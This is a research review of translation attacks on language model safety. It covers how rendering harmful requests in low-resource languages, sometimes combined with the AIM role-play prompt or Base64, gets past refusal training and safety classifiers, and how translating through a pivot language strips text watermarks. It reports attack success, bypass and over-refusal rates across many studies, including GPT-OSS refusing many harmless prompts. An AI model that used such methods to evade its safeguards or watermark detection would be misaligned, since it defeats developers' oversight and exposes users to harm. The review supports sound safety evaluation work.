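# Translation as an attack on language model safety mechanisms

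## What translation changes and what safety mechanisms read

A translation attack restates a text in another language so that a safety mechanism around a language model stops working on it. The text may be a harmful request that the model would refuse in English, or something the model wrote that carries a hidden mark identifying it as machine-made. Either way, the attacker keeps most of the meaning but replaces nearly all the words.

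Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, covers many languages because the web does. Developers then train the models further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and some add separate filters. This safety work concentrated on English, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, which tested models in other languages.

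### One sentence into Spanish and back

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and gives each one a number. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that English tokens average about four characters, and the number of tokens in a given text varies with the model, the encoding and the language.

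Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, ran a sentence and its Spanish translation through the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "The dog eats the apples" becomes five tokens, one per word. "El perro come las manzanas" becomes eight, because "perro" splits into two tokens and "manzanas" into three. Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is therefore 1 for the English sentence and 1.6 for the Spanish one. The two sequences have no tokens in common. Two of the Spanish tokens, "come" and "man", are also English words, but their English meanings are unrelated to eating or apples. Newer tokenizers split text differently, but they also turn a sentence and its translation into different token sequences.

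Translation into Spanish preserves the dog, the apples and who eats what, but loses some detail. Spanish "come" covers both "eats" and "is eating", and "las manzanas" can mean particular apples or apples in general, so a translator going back into English has to choose. The result may be the original sentence or "The dog is eating the apples". Translating a sentence into another language and back is called back-translation, and the language in between, here Spanish, is the pivot language. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used back-translation through French to make paraphrases for training text classifiers. It kept the overall sense of a sentence well but gave them little control over the wording.

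Translation can also change the meaning of a request. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 sometimes interpreted a translated request for a computer script as a request for a play. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) include one showing that some harms change their meaning in translation, so multilingual safety systems miss them.

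### Refusal, classification and watermarking

Refusal learned in training is part of the model's own behaviour. Usually, people or other AI systems judge candidate answers, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well, which for harmful requests are refusals. The finished model contains no list of forbidden phrases that an engineer could translate.

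A safety classifier, which many papers call a guard model, is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The developer can block anything it labels unsafe. It may be much smaller than the model it protects, and it has its own training data, which may cover different languages.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that lets a detector recognise the text later. When several next words would work about equally well, the generating software can favour some of them according to a secret rule. The resulting pattern can't be detected from a single word choice, but it becomes detectable over a long passage.

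An attacker translates the prompt to keep the model from refusing it. Yong and colleagues translated English prompts into another language and the answers back into English, but only the first step affects whether the model refuses. The second makes the answer readable to the attacker and takes place outside the developer's system. A classifier that checks prompts therefore receives the translated request, and one that checks answers usually receives an answer in the other language. A speaker of that language needs neither translation step. Deng and colleagues separate the intentional attack from an unintentional case, in which people write in their own language and receive unsafe content because the safeguards are weaker in that language.

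The translation that defeats a watermark happens after the model has finished writing. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) describes an attack that gets an answer in a pivot language and then translates it into the language the attacker wants, which reduces detection to guesswork.

The watermark differs more fundamentally from refusal and classification because it is a pattern in word choices, while they are supposed to respond to meaning. A request for help with a crime is the same request in Swahili, and a perfect classifier would give it the same label in every language. When translation gets past refusal or a classifier, it exposes something that training failed to teach and that more or better training might teach. But translation removes the watermark by replacing the words, even if the detector works as intended. To survive, the watermark would have to depend on something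 that translation preserves.

### Two conditions for a translated attack

An attack on refusal or on a classifier succeeds only if two things are true of the translated request. The model must still understand it well enough to give a relevant answer, and the safety check must no longer fire. As a probability:

P(success) = P(model understands) × P(check stays silent, given that it understands)

Invented numbers show why the two factors need separate attention. Suppose a model understands 95% of requests in a widely used language and its safety check misses 5% of those. The attack then works about 5% of the time. In a rare language, the model might understand only 30% of requests while the check misses 90% of those, so the attack works 27% of the time. In a language between them, with 80% understood and half of those missed, the rate is 40%. The success rate can therefore peak in moderately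 rare languages, where the model is competent but the safety training is thin, rather than rise steadily as languages get rarer.

The measurements show signs of both factors. Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals for 79% of requests when they could pick among several languages. They sorted answers into harmful engagement, refusal and unclear. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests, but the attack still usually failed because two thirds of the answers were unclear, meaning they were nonsense, misreadings, or comments that gave the attacker nothing usable. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports a related pattern in small models. Among those without official support for languages other than English, attacks succeeded more often in high-resource languages such as Chinese and Italian than in low-resource ones such as Swahili. The paper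 attributes this to the models having learned enough Chinese or Italian in pretraining to carry out the request. It cautions against treating the low Swahili figures as evidence of safety, since a model that cannot read Swahili will rarely comply with a harmful request in it.

The idea behind the two conditions comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safety training, work. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a prompt relies on those abilities, the model answers instead of refusing.

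Wei and colleagues' main demonstration used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, presumably because its pretraining had included plenty of it, but its safety training probably had not. They listed translation as another case, alongside ciphers and Morse code, and noted that developers had claimed their safety training carried over between languages. Deng and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to languages, arguing that multilingual ability comes from pretraining and that later safety tuning does not adequately cover it.

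This explanation predicts a gap wherever a model's capabilities extend further than its safety training, but it does not account for why refusal learned in English carries over to some languages and not others. Yong and colleagues concede that they showed how the attack works but not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned the languages involved. Refusal failures are also more puzzling than classifier failures, because the same network interprets the request and fails to refuse it. The mismatch is easier to picture with a classifier, where one model interprets the request and another screens it.

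Wei and colleagues concluded from this analysis that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. They argued that scale alone would not achieve this, since a larger model may gain abilities faster than its safety training expands to cover them. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues later described the difficulty as a failure of safety to generalize across inputs with the same meaning, and used translation as one of their test cases. The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2023, and in 2026 Lemofouet and colleagues still concluded that safety alignment learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages.

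### How studies score attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. It depends on how graders classify unclear answers. Yong and colleagues, for example, counted it as a refusal when the model said it did not understand the language. They also reported a combined rate for each group of languages. This rate counts a request as a success if it receives a harmful answer in any language in the group, so it is always at least as high as the rate for the group's most successful language.

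The attack success rate after translation includes requests that the model also answers unsafely in English, while the translation bypass rate excludes them. If a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests unsafely in English and 28 unsafely after translation, with 8 in both groups, the attack success rate after translation is 28%. The bypass rate is 20 of the 90 requests it answered safely in English, or about 22%.

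The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that had to deal with over-refusal, though its "backtranslation" doesn't involve translating between languages. After the model answers a prompt, a second model guesses the request from the answer alone. The first model then receives the guessed request, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. The guess tends to state the request plainly, without the attacker's disguise. Against one automated jailbreak method, the defence raised the share of attacks that GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood from 36% to 88%. But a bad guess can make a harmless prompt look harmful,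 so where they could, Wang and colleagues ignored any guess that made the actual answer too improbable. Elsewhere in this report, back-translation means translating text into another language and back.

Classifiers and watermark detectors produce a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. AUROC measures how well the score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a watermarked text, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With ten texts of each kind there are 100 pairs to compare, and if the watermarked text scores higher in 87 of them, the AUROC is 0.87. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can hide a threshold that fails in another language. For example, a classifier may separate harmful from harmless prompts equally well in Thai and English but give all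 the Thai prompts lower scores, so a threshold chosen on English prompts will miss harmful Thai ones.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, but studies draw the line in different places. Deng and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most models. They call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English accounts for 40.6% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl and, by a different survey, 49.6% of websites. Neither figure is a count of the tokens that any model trained on. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists Korean at 0.84%, Kyrgyz at 0.013% and Maltese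 at 0.003%.

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets they have. It measures unlabelled text by Wikipedia pages and counts the labelled datasets in two large catalogues. The classes range from 0, which has 2,191 languages with almost no data of either kind, to 5, which has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Yong and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

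The two schemes differ on languages that matter in the experiments. Deng and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium-resource, while Yong and colleagues classify Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little consensus on what it means.

A model's ability to understand a request depends mostly on unlabelled text, while its safety check depends on labelled examples, such as judgements about which answer is better or which prompt is harmful. Persian has far more of the first than the second. It accounts for 0.70% of the crawled pages, which makes it a medium-resource language by web share, and one Persian corpus holds 72.9 billion tokens. But Mortazavi and colleagues list preference data, which is used to train refusals, among the resources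 it still lacks. By Wei and colleagues' reasoning, such a language is more exposed to translation attacks than one the model barely understands.

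## How often translated requests get past refusal

The best-known figure for translation attacks is 79%, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered in 2023 when an attacker could try several low-resource languages. Two other studies from the same period found much lower averages for OpenAI's models, between 6% and 16%. Much of the difference comes from which languages the researchers chose and how they counted successes.

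### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues started from AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 short, direct instructions to do something harmful. They used Google Translate to put each one into twelve languages, four from each of their three resource tiers, and sent the results to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with randomness turned off. They graded the answers by hand. In the original English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to five of the 520 requests (0.96%).

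The 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries each request in four low-resource languages and needs only one to work. The rates for the individual languages were 53.08% for Zulu, 43.08% for Scots Gaelic, 28.85% for Hmong and 15.96% for Guarani. An attacker who picked one of the four at random would have succeeded about 35% of the time.

Pooling adds so much because GPT-4 failed to refuse different requests in different languages. If these failures had been independent, the chance of a request not getting through in any of the four languages would have been 0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840, or about 16%, and the pooled success rate would have been 84%. The measured rate is not far below that. If GPT-4 had instead failed on the same requests in every language, the pooled rate would have been no higher than the 53% for Zulu alone.

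The pooled figure also overstates how well translation compares with other jailbreaks. In tests by Yong and colleagues, AIM, a role-play prompt popular at the time, succeeded on 55.77% of the English requests in a single attempt. A single attempt in Zulu did about as well, and translation did better only with four attempts. AIM's answers were also more detailed than the translated ones, a difference that a success rate does not measure.

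The attack was much weaker outside the low-resource tier. The pooled rate was 21.92% for the mid-resource languages and 10.96% for the high-resource ones, and no language in either tier reached 15% on its own. GPT-4 gave harmful answers slightly less often in Italian than in English.

### MultiJail and the accidental case

Deng and colleagues assembled MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts, to measure both accidental exposure and deliberate attacks. Most of the prompts came from a collection Anthropic built by having testers try to provoke bad answers, and 15 came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages. Google Translate put the answers into English, and GPT-4 then graded them. In a pilot, its grades agreed closely with those of human graders.

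To test the accidental case, the team sent the translated prompts with nothing added. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and to an average of 10.19% of those in the other nine languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.95% and 5.96%.

Deng and colleagues found that speakers of low-resource languages face about three times the risk faced by speakers of high-resource languages such as Chinese and Italian. ChatGPT's rates were 14.92% in low-resource languages and 4.34% in high-resource ones, and GPT-4's were 10.16% and 3.60%. Compared with English, the risk in low-resource languages was about 24 times as high for ChatGPT and 11 times as high for GPT-4.

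Each of these averages covers only three languages, so a single language can dominate it. ChatGPT's low-resource average is high mainly because of Bengali, at 28.25%. The other two languages, Swahili and Javanese, were at 7.94% and 8.57%, well below medium-resource Thai at 18.10%. Languages with less text had more unsafe answers on average, but not in every case.

Deng and Yong's teams tested the same version of GPT-4, and their language lists overlap:

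| Language | AdvBench, machine translation | MultiJail, human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |

The results agree well, given that the prompts, translators and graders all differed. The gap between 79% and 6% therefore comes more from the choice of languages and the method of counting than from the prompts. Yong's team included languages as rare as Hmong and pooled the results, while Deng's team reported averages, and the rarest languages it tested were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. When Deng's team pooled those three languages, GPT-4's rate rose from 10.16% to 22.86%.

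In the test of deliberate attacks, each translated prompt was preceded by AIM, a role-play instruction left in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.06% when the prompt was also in English and 80.92% across the other languages. GPT-4's rose from 28.25% to 40.71%. Most of the unsafe responses were due to AIM, with translation adding about 9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was almost the same for high- and low-resource languages.

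Translating AIM as well made the attack weaker. ChatGPT's rate fell to 58.66%, with the steepest drop in the low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model no longer fully understood the instruction. A long role-play prompt is harder to understand than a plain request, so translating it can hurt the attack more than it helps.

### XSafety's wider definition of unsafe

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 test items in each of ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected the machine translations. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English items and to an average of 15.9% in the other languages, ranging from 8.1% in Chinese to 37.4% in Bengali. For Google's PaLM-2, the rates were 10.3% in English and 18.7% in the other languages. ChatGPT's lead over PaLM-2 was therefore 9.3 percentage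 points in English but only 2.8 in the other languages.

XSafety's rates are not comparable with those for AdvBench, because many XSafety items are not requests for help with something harmful. Some invite the model to agree with a prejudiced remark. Others are multiple-choice questions about physical safety. ChatGPT did worst on these, but an unsafe answer may only mean that the model didn't know something was dangerous.

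The grading was also rough. ChatGPT judged most of the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. The 11.5% error rate is not much smaller than the average gap between English and the other languages, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

Wang and colleagues then instructed ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. Unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7% on three categories of items in four languages. ChatGPT had evidently learned some safe behaviour that it did not reliably show when prompted in a language other than English.

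### Later commercial models

By 2026, plain translation had become a weak attack on several commercial models, though the models tested were no longer new. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, each of which makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl. To keep bad translations from distorting the results, they used only the 47 prompts whose back-translations came closest to the original English.

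Harmful answers stayed below 10% for every model except DeepSeek-V3, which reached 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but with so few prompts the differences in harmful answers between languages were not statistically significant.

Marx and Dunaiski wrongly present this as a steep fall from 2023. They compare it with the 83.49% that Deng's team measured for ChatGPT in Swahili, which includes the AIM instruction. The matching figure for translation alone is 7.94%, so the rate on MultiJail had little room to fall. The Zulu results are better evidence of change. GPT-4 answered more than half of the AdvBench requests in Zulu, and none of the newer models came close to that rate on the MultiJail prompts, though part of the drop may be due to differences between the two sets of prompts.

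Requests spread over several turns remained far more effective, producing harmful answers in 52.7% to 83.6% of English conversations, depending on the model. For these longer conversations, Marx and Dunaiski also had native-speaking translators correct the machine-translated opening message and then carry on the exchange themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The success rate rose from 45.71% to 58.02% in isiXhosa and from 49.09% to 61.74% in isiZulu. They conclude that poor translation, rather than stronger safeguards, had kept the automated rates down in those languages. The automated conversations had also produced more irrelevant and garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which supports this reading.

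Better translation probably contributed to the gain, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of other factors. The English rate rose by about 15 points when people took over, from 72.73% to 88.05%, although there was nothing to translate. A person who can react to a refusal is a better attacker than a fixed script in any language. Success also varied between individuals, from 29% to 79% among the isiZulu speakers. The automated averages appear to cover all seven models, while the people tested only three, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model Marx and Dunaiski found most resistant.

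*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a larger gap for another commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on weaker evidence. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. The study used just 14 prompts per language. The English prompts were blunt, while the others often placed the request in a cultural or historical setting, so the prompts differed in more than language. The software also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance.

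### Eight open models in 60 languages

The widest recent comparison comes from ETH Zurich. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviour, and produced versions in 60 languages, including English.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the team used templates. A model replaced the harmful terms in each request with labelled gaps, translated the harmless remainder, and then filled the gaps directly in the new language. Paraphrases and different fillings produced up to 15 versions of each request in each language. A separate model judged the answers.

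The method changes the wording of a request as well as its language, so the table below gives two English rates, one for the original HarmBench requests and one for English requests that went through the template process. The second is the fairer baseline for the translations. The team measured over-refusal by filling the same templates with harmless content.

| Model | English, original | English, from templates | Translated | Over-refusal |
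|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Neither Olmo nor GPT-OSS gave a harmful answer to the original English requests, so an English test would not have shown the difference between them. After translation, Olmo's rate of harmful answers was 13.7% and GPT-OSS's was 0.4%. Because Olmo had answered every original request safely, its 13.7% is also its translation bypass rate.

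Llama's rate, by contrast, fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% after translation. The templates alone, still in English, lowered it to 8.0%, so about two thirds of the drop came from rewording the requests rather than translating them.

Size does not explain the ranking. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus had a higher translated rate than the 8-billion-parameter version, and the newer 8-billion-parameter model beat both. Neuwinger and colleagues think a model's rank depends more on how its developers aligned it.

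Rates varied widely by language, from 2.4% to 25.8% for Olmo and from 0.4% to 16.0% for Llama, so Llama was less safe in some languages than in English despite its better average. Olmo's highest rates were not in the rarest languages, since Maltese, Yoruba and Zulu were all between 15% and 17%. This fits the idea that attacks work best where a model understands the language well but has had little safety training in it. In Zulu, the eight models ranged from 1.2% to 15.2%, far below GPT-4's 53% in 2023, though the requests were again different.

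The team repeated the test with 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, many of which hide the harmful request behind a story or a pretext. Olmo and the two older Apertus models were again less safe after translation, and Qwen and GPT-OSS again stayed below 1%. Gemma had been slightly safer in translation on HarmBench, but on WildGuardMix its rate rose from 0.8% to 3.2%. Whether a model has a language gap can therefore depend on the kind of prompt.

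GPT-OSS has a low attack success rate partly because it refuses so many requests, including 31.8% of the harmless HarmBench variants and 45.1% of the harmless WildGuardMix ones. Qwen came close to combining a low attack success rate with few unnecessary refusals on HarmBench, where it refused only 3.5% of the harmless variants, but it refused 17.0% of the harmless WildGuardMix prompts.

These over-refusal figures may be too high. Neuwinger and colleagues had native or fluent speakers with AI safety experience check the labels, and the speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals may have been reasonable. Mislabeling can't explain the whole difference between GPT-OSS and Qwen, though, because both models received the same prompts.

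A further test replaced generic terms with local ones, such as real organisations and events from the countries where people speak each language. This lowered the attack success rate for most models. But when the rest of the wording stayed the same, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded did so in both the generic and local versions. As with GPT-4 in 2023, trying more variants uncovered failures that any single variant would have missed.

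### Role-play prompts and tools

Deng observed that translation can weaken an elaborate jailbreak, and the same effect has since been found in other models. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small, older models on WildJailbreak prompts, many of which are long role-play scenarios. Translating the prompts into Bengali raised the refusal rate by 27.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 41.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the models did not refuse, their answers were also less harmful outside English.

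*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* attributes the result to the models being worse at following long role-play in other languages, which is a likelier explanation than the models being safer. Bad translation probably wasn't the cause, because a judge model found that 99.7% of the translated prompts had kept their intent. The paper recommends reporting direct and disguised requests separately. A combined average could show no language gap even if translation made direct requests more dangerous and disguised ones less so.

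Low rates in ordinary chat may not hold when a model can use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models access to a tool and sent them harmful requests in seven languages. When the models answered without calling the tool, 2.0% of the 6,868 responses were harmful. Qwen3.5-27B gave no harmful answers in those cases, but it did give some after using the tool. Its near-zero rate in the ETH panel, which reflects its responses to chat messages, is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle retrieved material.

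When Gemma-4-31B did not call the tool, it still gave harmful answers in 1.7% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the language. These rates exclude cases where it called the tool, so they are not comparable with its 4.2% on HarmBench.

### What the laboratories publish

Developers' safety reports do little to show whether their models refuse equally well in every language. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model's score on automated safety-policy tests in several languages changed by less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table gives only the change, not the failure rate, so the model could be failing on 1% of prompts or on 20%.

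Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model did slightly worse than its recent predecessors on harmful requests made in a single message. It reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to such requests at a high rate and rarely refused harmless ones. These results are not broken down by language, so they don't show whether the remaining failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few languages.

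OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The warning is about alignment tests, not refusals, but it applies just as well to a model tested mainly in English.

An absolute rate averaged across languages can still hide large differences between them. In the ETH panel, Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the translated requests overall, but to 15.5% of those in one language.

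## Telling a language gap from a measurement error

A harmful answer to a translated request does not prove that translation caused the failure, because the model might have answered the same request in English. A bad translation can also make a request harmless, and a grader can misread the answer. Some of these errors raise the measured attack success rate and others lower it, and researchers can't assume they cancel out.

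### Requests that already fail in English

The translation bypass rate deals with one of these problems by leaving out requests that already get unsafe responses in English. If 10 of 100 requests get unsafe responses in English, and 27 of the other 90 get them after translation, the bypass rate is 30%. The attack success rate after translation could be between 27% and 37%, depending on how many of the first 10 still get unsafe responses.

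The bypass rate, though, counts only responses that change from safe to unsafe. If 6 of the 10 English failures turn safe after translation, the attack success rate rises from 10% to 31%. This increase of 21 percentage points is well below the bypass rate of 30%.

Chance alone can produce some of these changes, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. Suppose a model answers every harmful request unsafely one time in five, whatever the language. It would give unsafe answers in Zulu to about 20% of the requests it had refused in English, so the bypass rate would be about 20% even though the language made no difference. Running the English prompts a second time would reveal the problem, since about 20% of the requests refused on the first run would get unsafe answers on the second.

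### Ten models in 79 languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) measured the bypass rate for ten widely deployed models in 78 low-resource languages, with English as the baseline. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Even the lower figure is above 13.7%, the highest average rate after translation among the eight open models the ETH Zurich team tested on HarmBench.

The choice of prompts may explain part of that difference. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same evaluation, which collected more than 210,000 answers from ten models in 78 low-resource languages, using about 266 prompts per language. The prompts came from five existing datasets and included harmful, controversial and safe ones. In some categories, such as medical advice and misinformation, a model can give an unsafe answer simply by being wrong. Welo Data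 translated the prompts with commercial software, had people review some of the translations, and graded the answers automatically.

Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, so it has an interest in finding large gaps. A press text from the company (Welo Data, 2026) reports that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from under 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. These are the worst cases, and the average rises were smaller. The company groups the models by the size of the rise, from less than 6 percentage points to between 20 and 25. The models with the smallest rises gave many unsafe answers in every language, so they were not the safest.

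Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones, and that word order made no meaningful difference. Migone found that broadly the same language families were riskiest across models. But that ranking is confounded with degenerate (broken-down) translations, so the models may be less safe in those languages, or the translation software may be worse at them.

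Differences between models are stronger evidence because every model received the same translated prompts. Migone found that the pattern across families varied significantly from model to model, and that this variation remained under every control in the analysis.

Even so, the study does not rank the models reliably. Migone calculated the bypass rate under three schemes for conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme, although their answers stayed the same.

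In an invented example, model A refuses 90 of 100 requests in English and then fails on 27 of those after translation, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B refuses only 60 in English and fails on 15 of those after translation, a rate of 25%. Model B's rate is lower, but it covers only the 60 requests the model refused in English, which are probably the easier ones. If model A also refuses those 60 in English and fails on 12 of them after translation, its rate on the shared set is 20%, lower than model B's.

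### Errors in translation and grading

Machine translation can fail in ways that are not visible in a safety score. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reports 978 failed translations in a project that needed about 6,800. In a pilot, the translating models had produced malformed files, incomplete conversations and text that resembled a refusal. If nobody notices such text, it becomes the test prompt, the model under test gives a harmless reply, and the grader records a safe answer.

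Poor translation also doesn't always shift the results in the same direction. Marx and Dunaiski attributed low attack rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to it. But when Deng and colleagues replaced MultiJail's human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%.

Graders can also mistake incomprehension for refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* separates the two in an audit. The models received harmful requests in English and retrieved a web page either in English or translated into another language. Among closed models, refusals fell from 49.1% with English pages to 43.2% with translated ones, while 9.0% of the answers to translated pages cited language difficulties. A grader that counted both refusals and those answers as safe would have missed the fall in refusals.

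Some models fail to answer most prompts in certain languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Its 9.0% attack success rate in Amharic on WildGuardMix is therefore based on the minority of prompts it could answer, which are unlikely to be typical.

A test item meant to measure safety can also measure ability. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model reproduced song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. On other prompts, it gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages. The paper acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of that gap came from translation errors, mistakes by the classifier that graded the answers, limited pretraining data or cultural framing. Its 24% unsafe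 rate for one group of Yoruba prompts is based on six answers graded unsafe, none of which a Yoruba speaker had checked.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) credits an earlier study by Shen and colleagues with reporting the two conditions for a successful attack separately, first how many answers are relevant and then how many of those are harmful.

Most large studies use a language model as the grader, and the language it reads the answers in can matter more than the attack. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) graded the same answers twice, once in the original language and once after Google Translate had translated them into English. For a Claude Sonnet model tested on 105 harmful behaviours in Yoruba, the attack success rate was 41.9% when graded in the original language and 14.3% after back-translation. The share of answers showing that the model had recognised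 the request's intent also changed, rising from 51.4% to 96.2% for GPT-4o in Zulu and falling from 88.6% to 78.1% for Sonnet. The comparison can't separate translation errors from differences between the two graders.

Checking a grader against human judgments is also harder outside English. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) measured agreement between native speakers on 100 answers per language, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.86 in English but between 0.70 and 0.72 in Bengali, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Telugu and German. In the study's preliminary tests, the grader was more accurate when it read answers in the original language.

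### Treating refusal as an exam

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate several of these influences together. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty. If strong students in one country keep missing a question that equally strong students elsewhere answer correctly, the question may have changed in translation. The researchers treated models as students, harmful prompts as questions and safe responses as correct answers.

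They ran the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages on 16 models from five developers. Each model ran at up to four settings that controlled the randomness of its answers, which made 61 configurations. With ten answers per prompt from each configuration, the total came to 1.9 million. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and the team then fitted this formula:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

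| Symbol | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | how safe the model is in general | model |
| δ | how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language | model and language |
| β | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | prompt |
| γ | how much harder the language makes prompts in general | language |
| τ | how much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond the general effect | prompt and language |
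| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | prompt |

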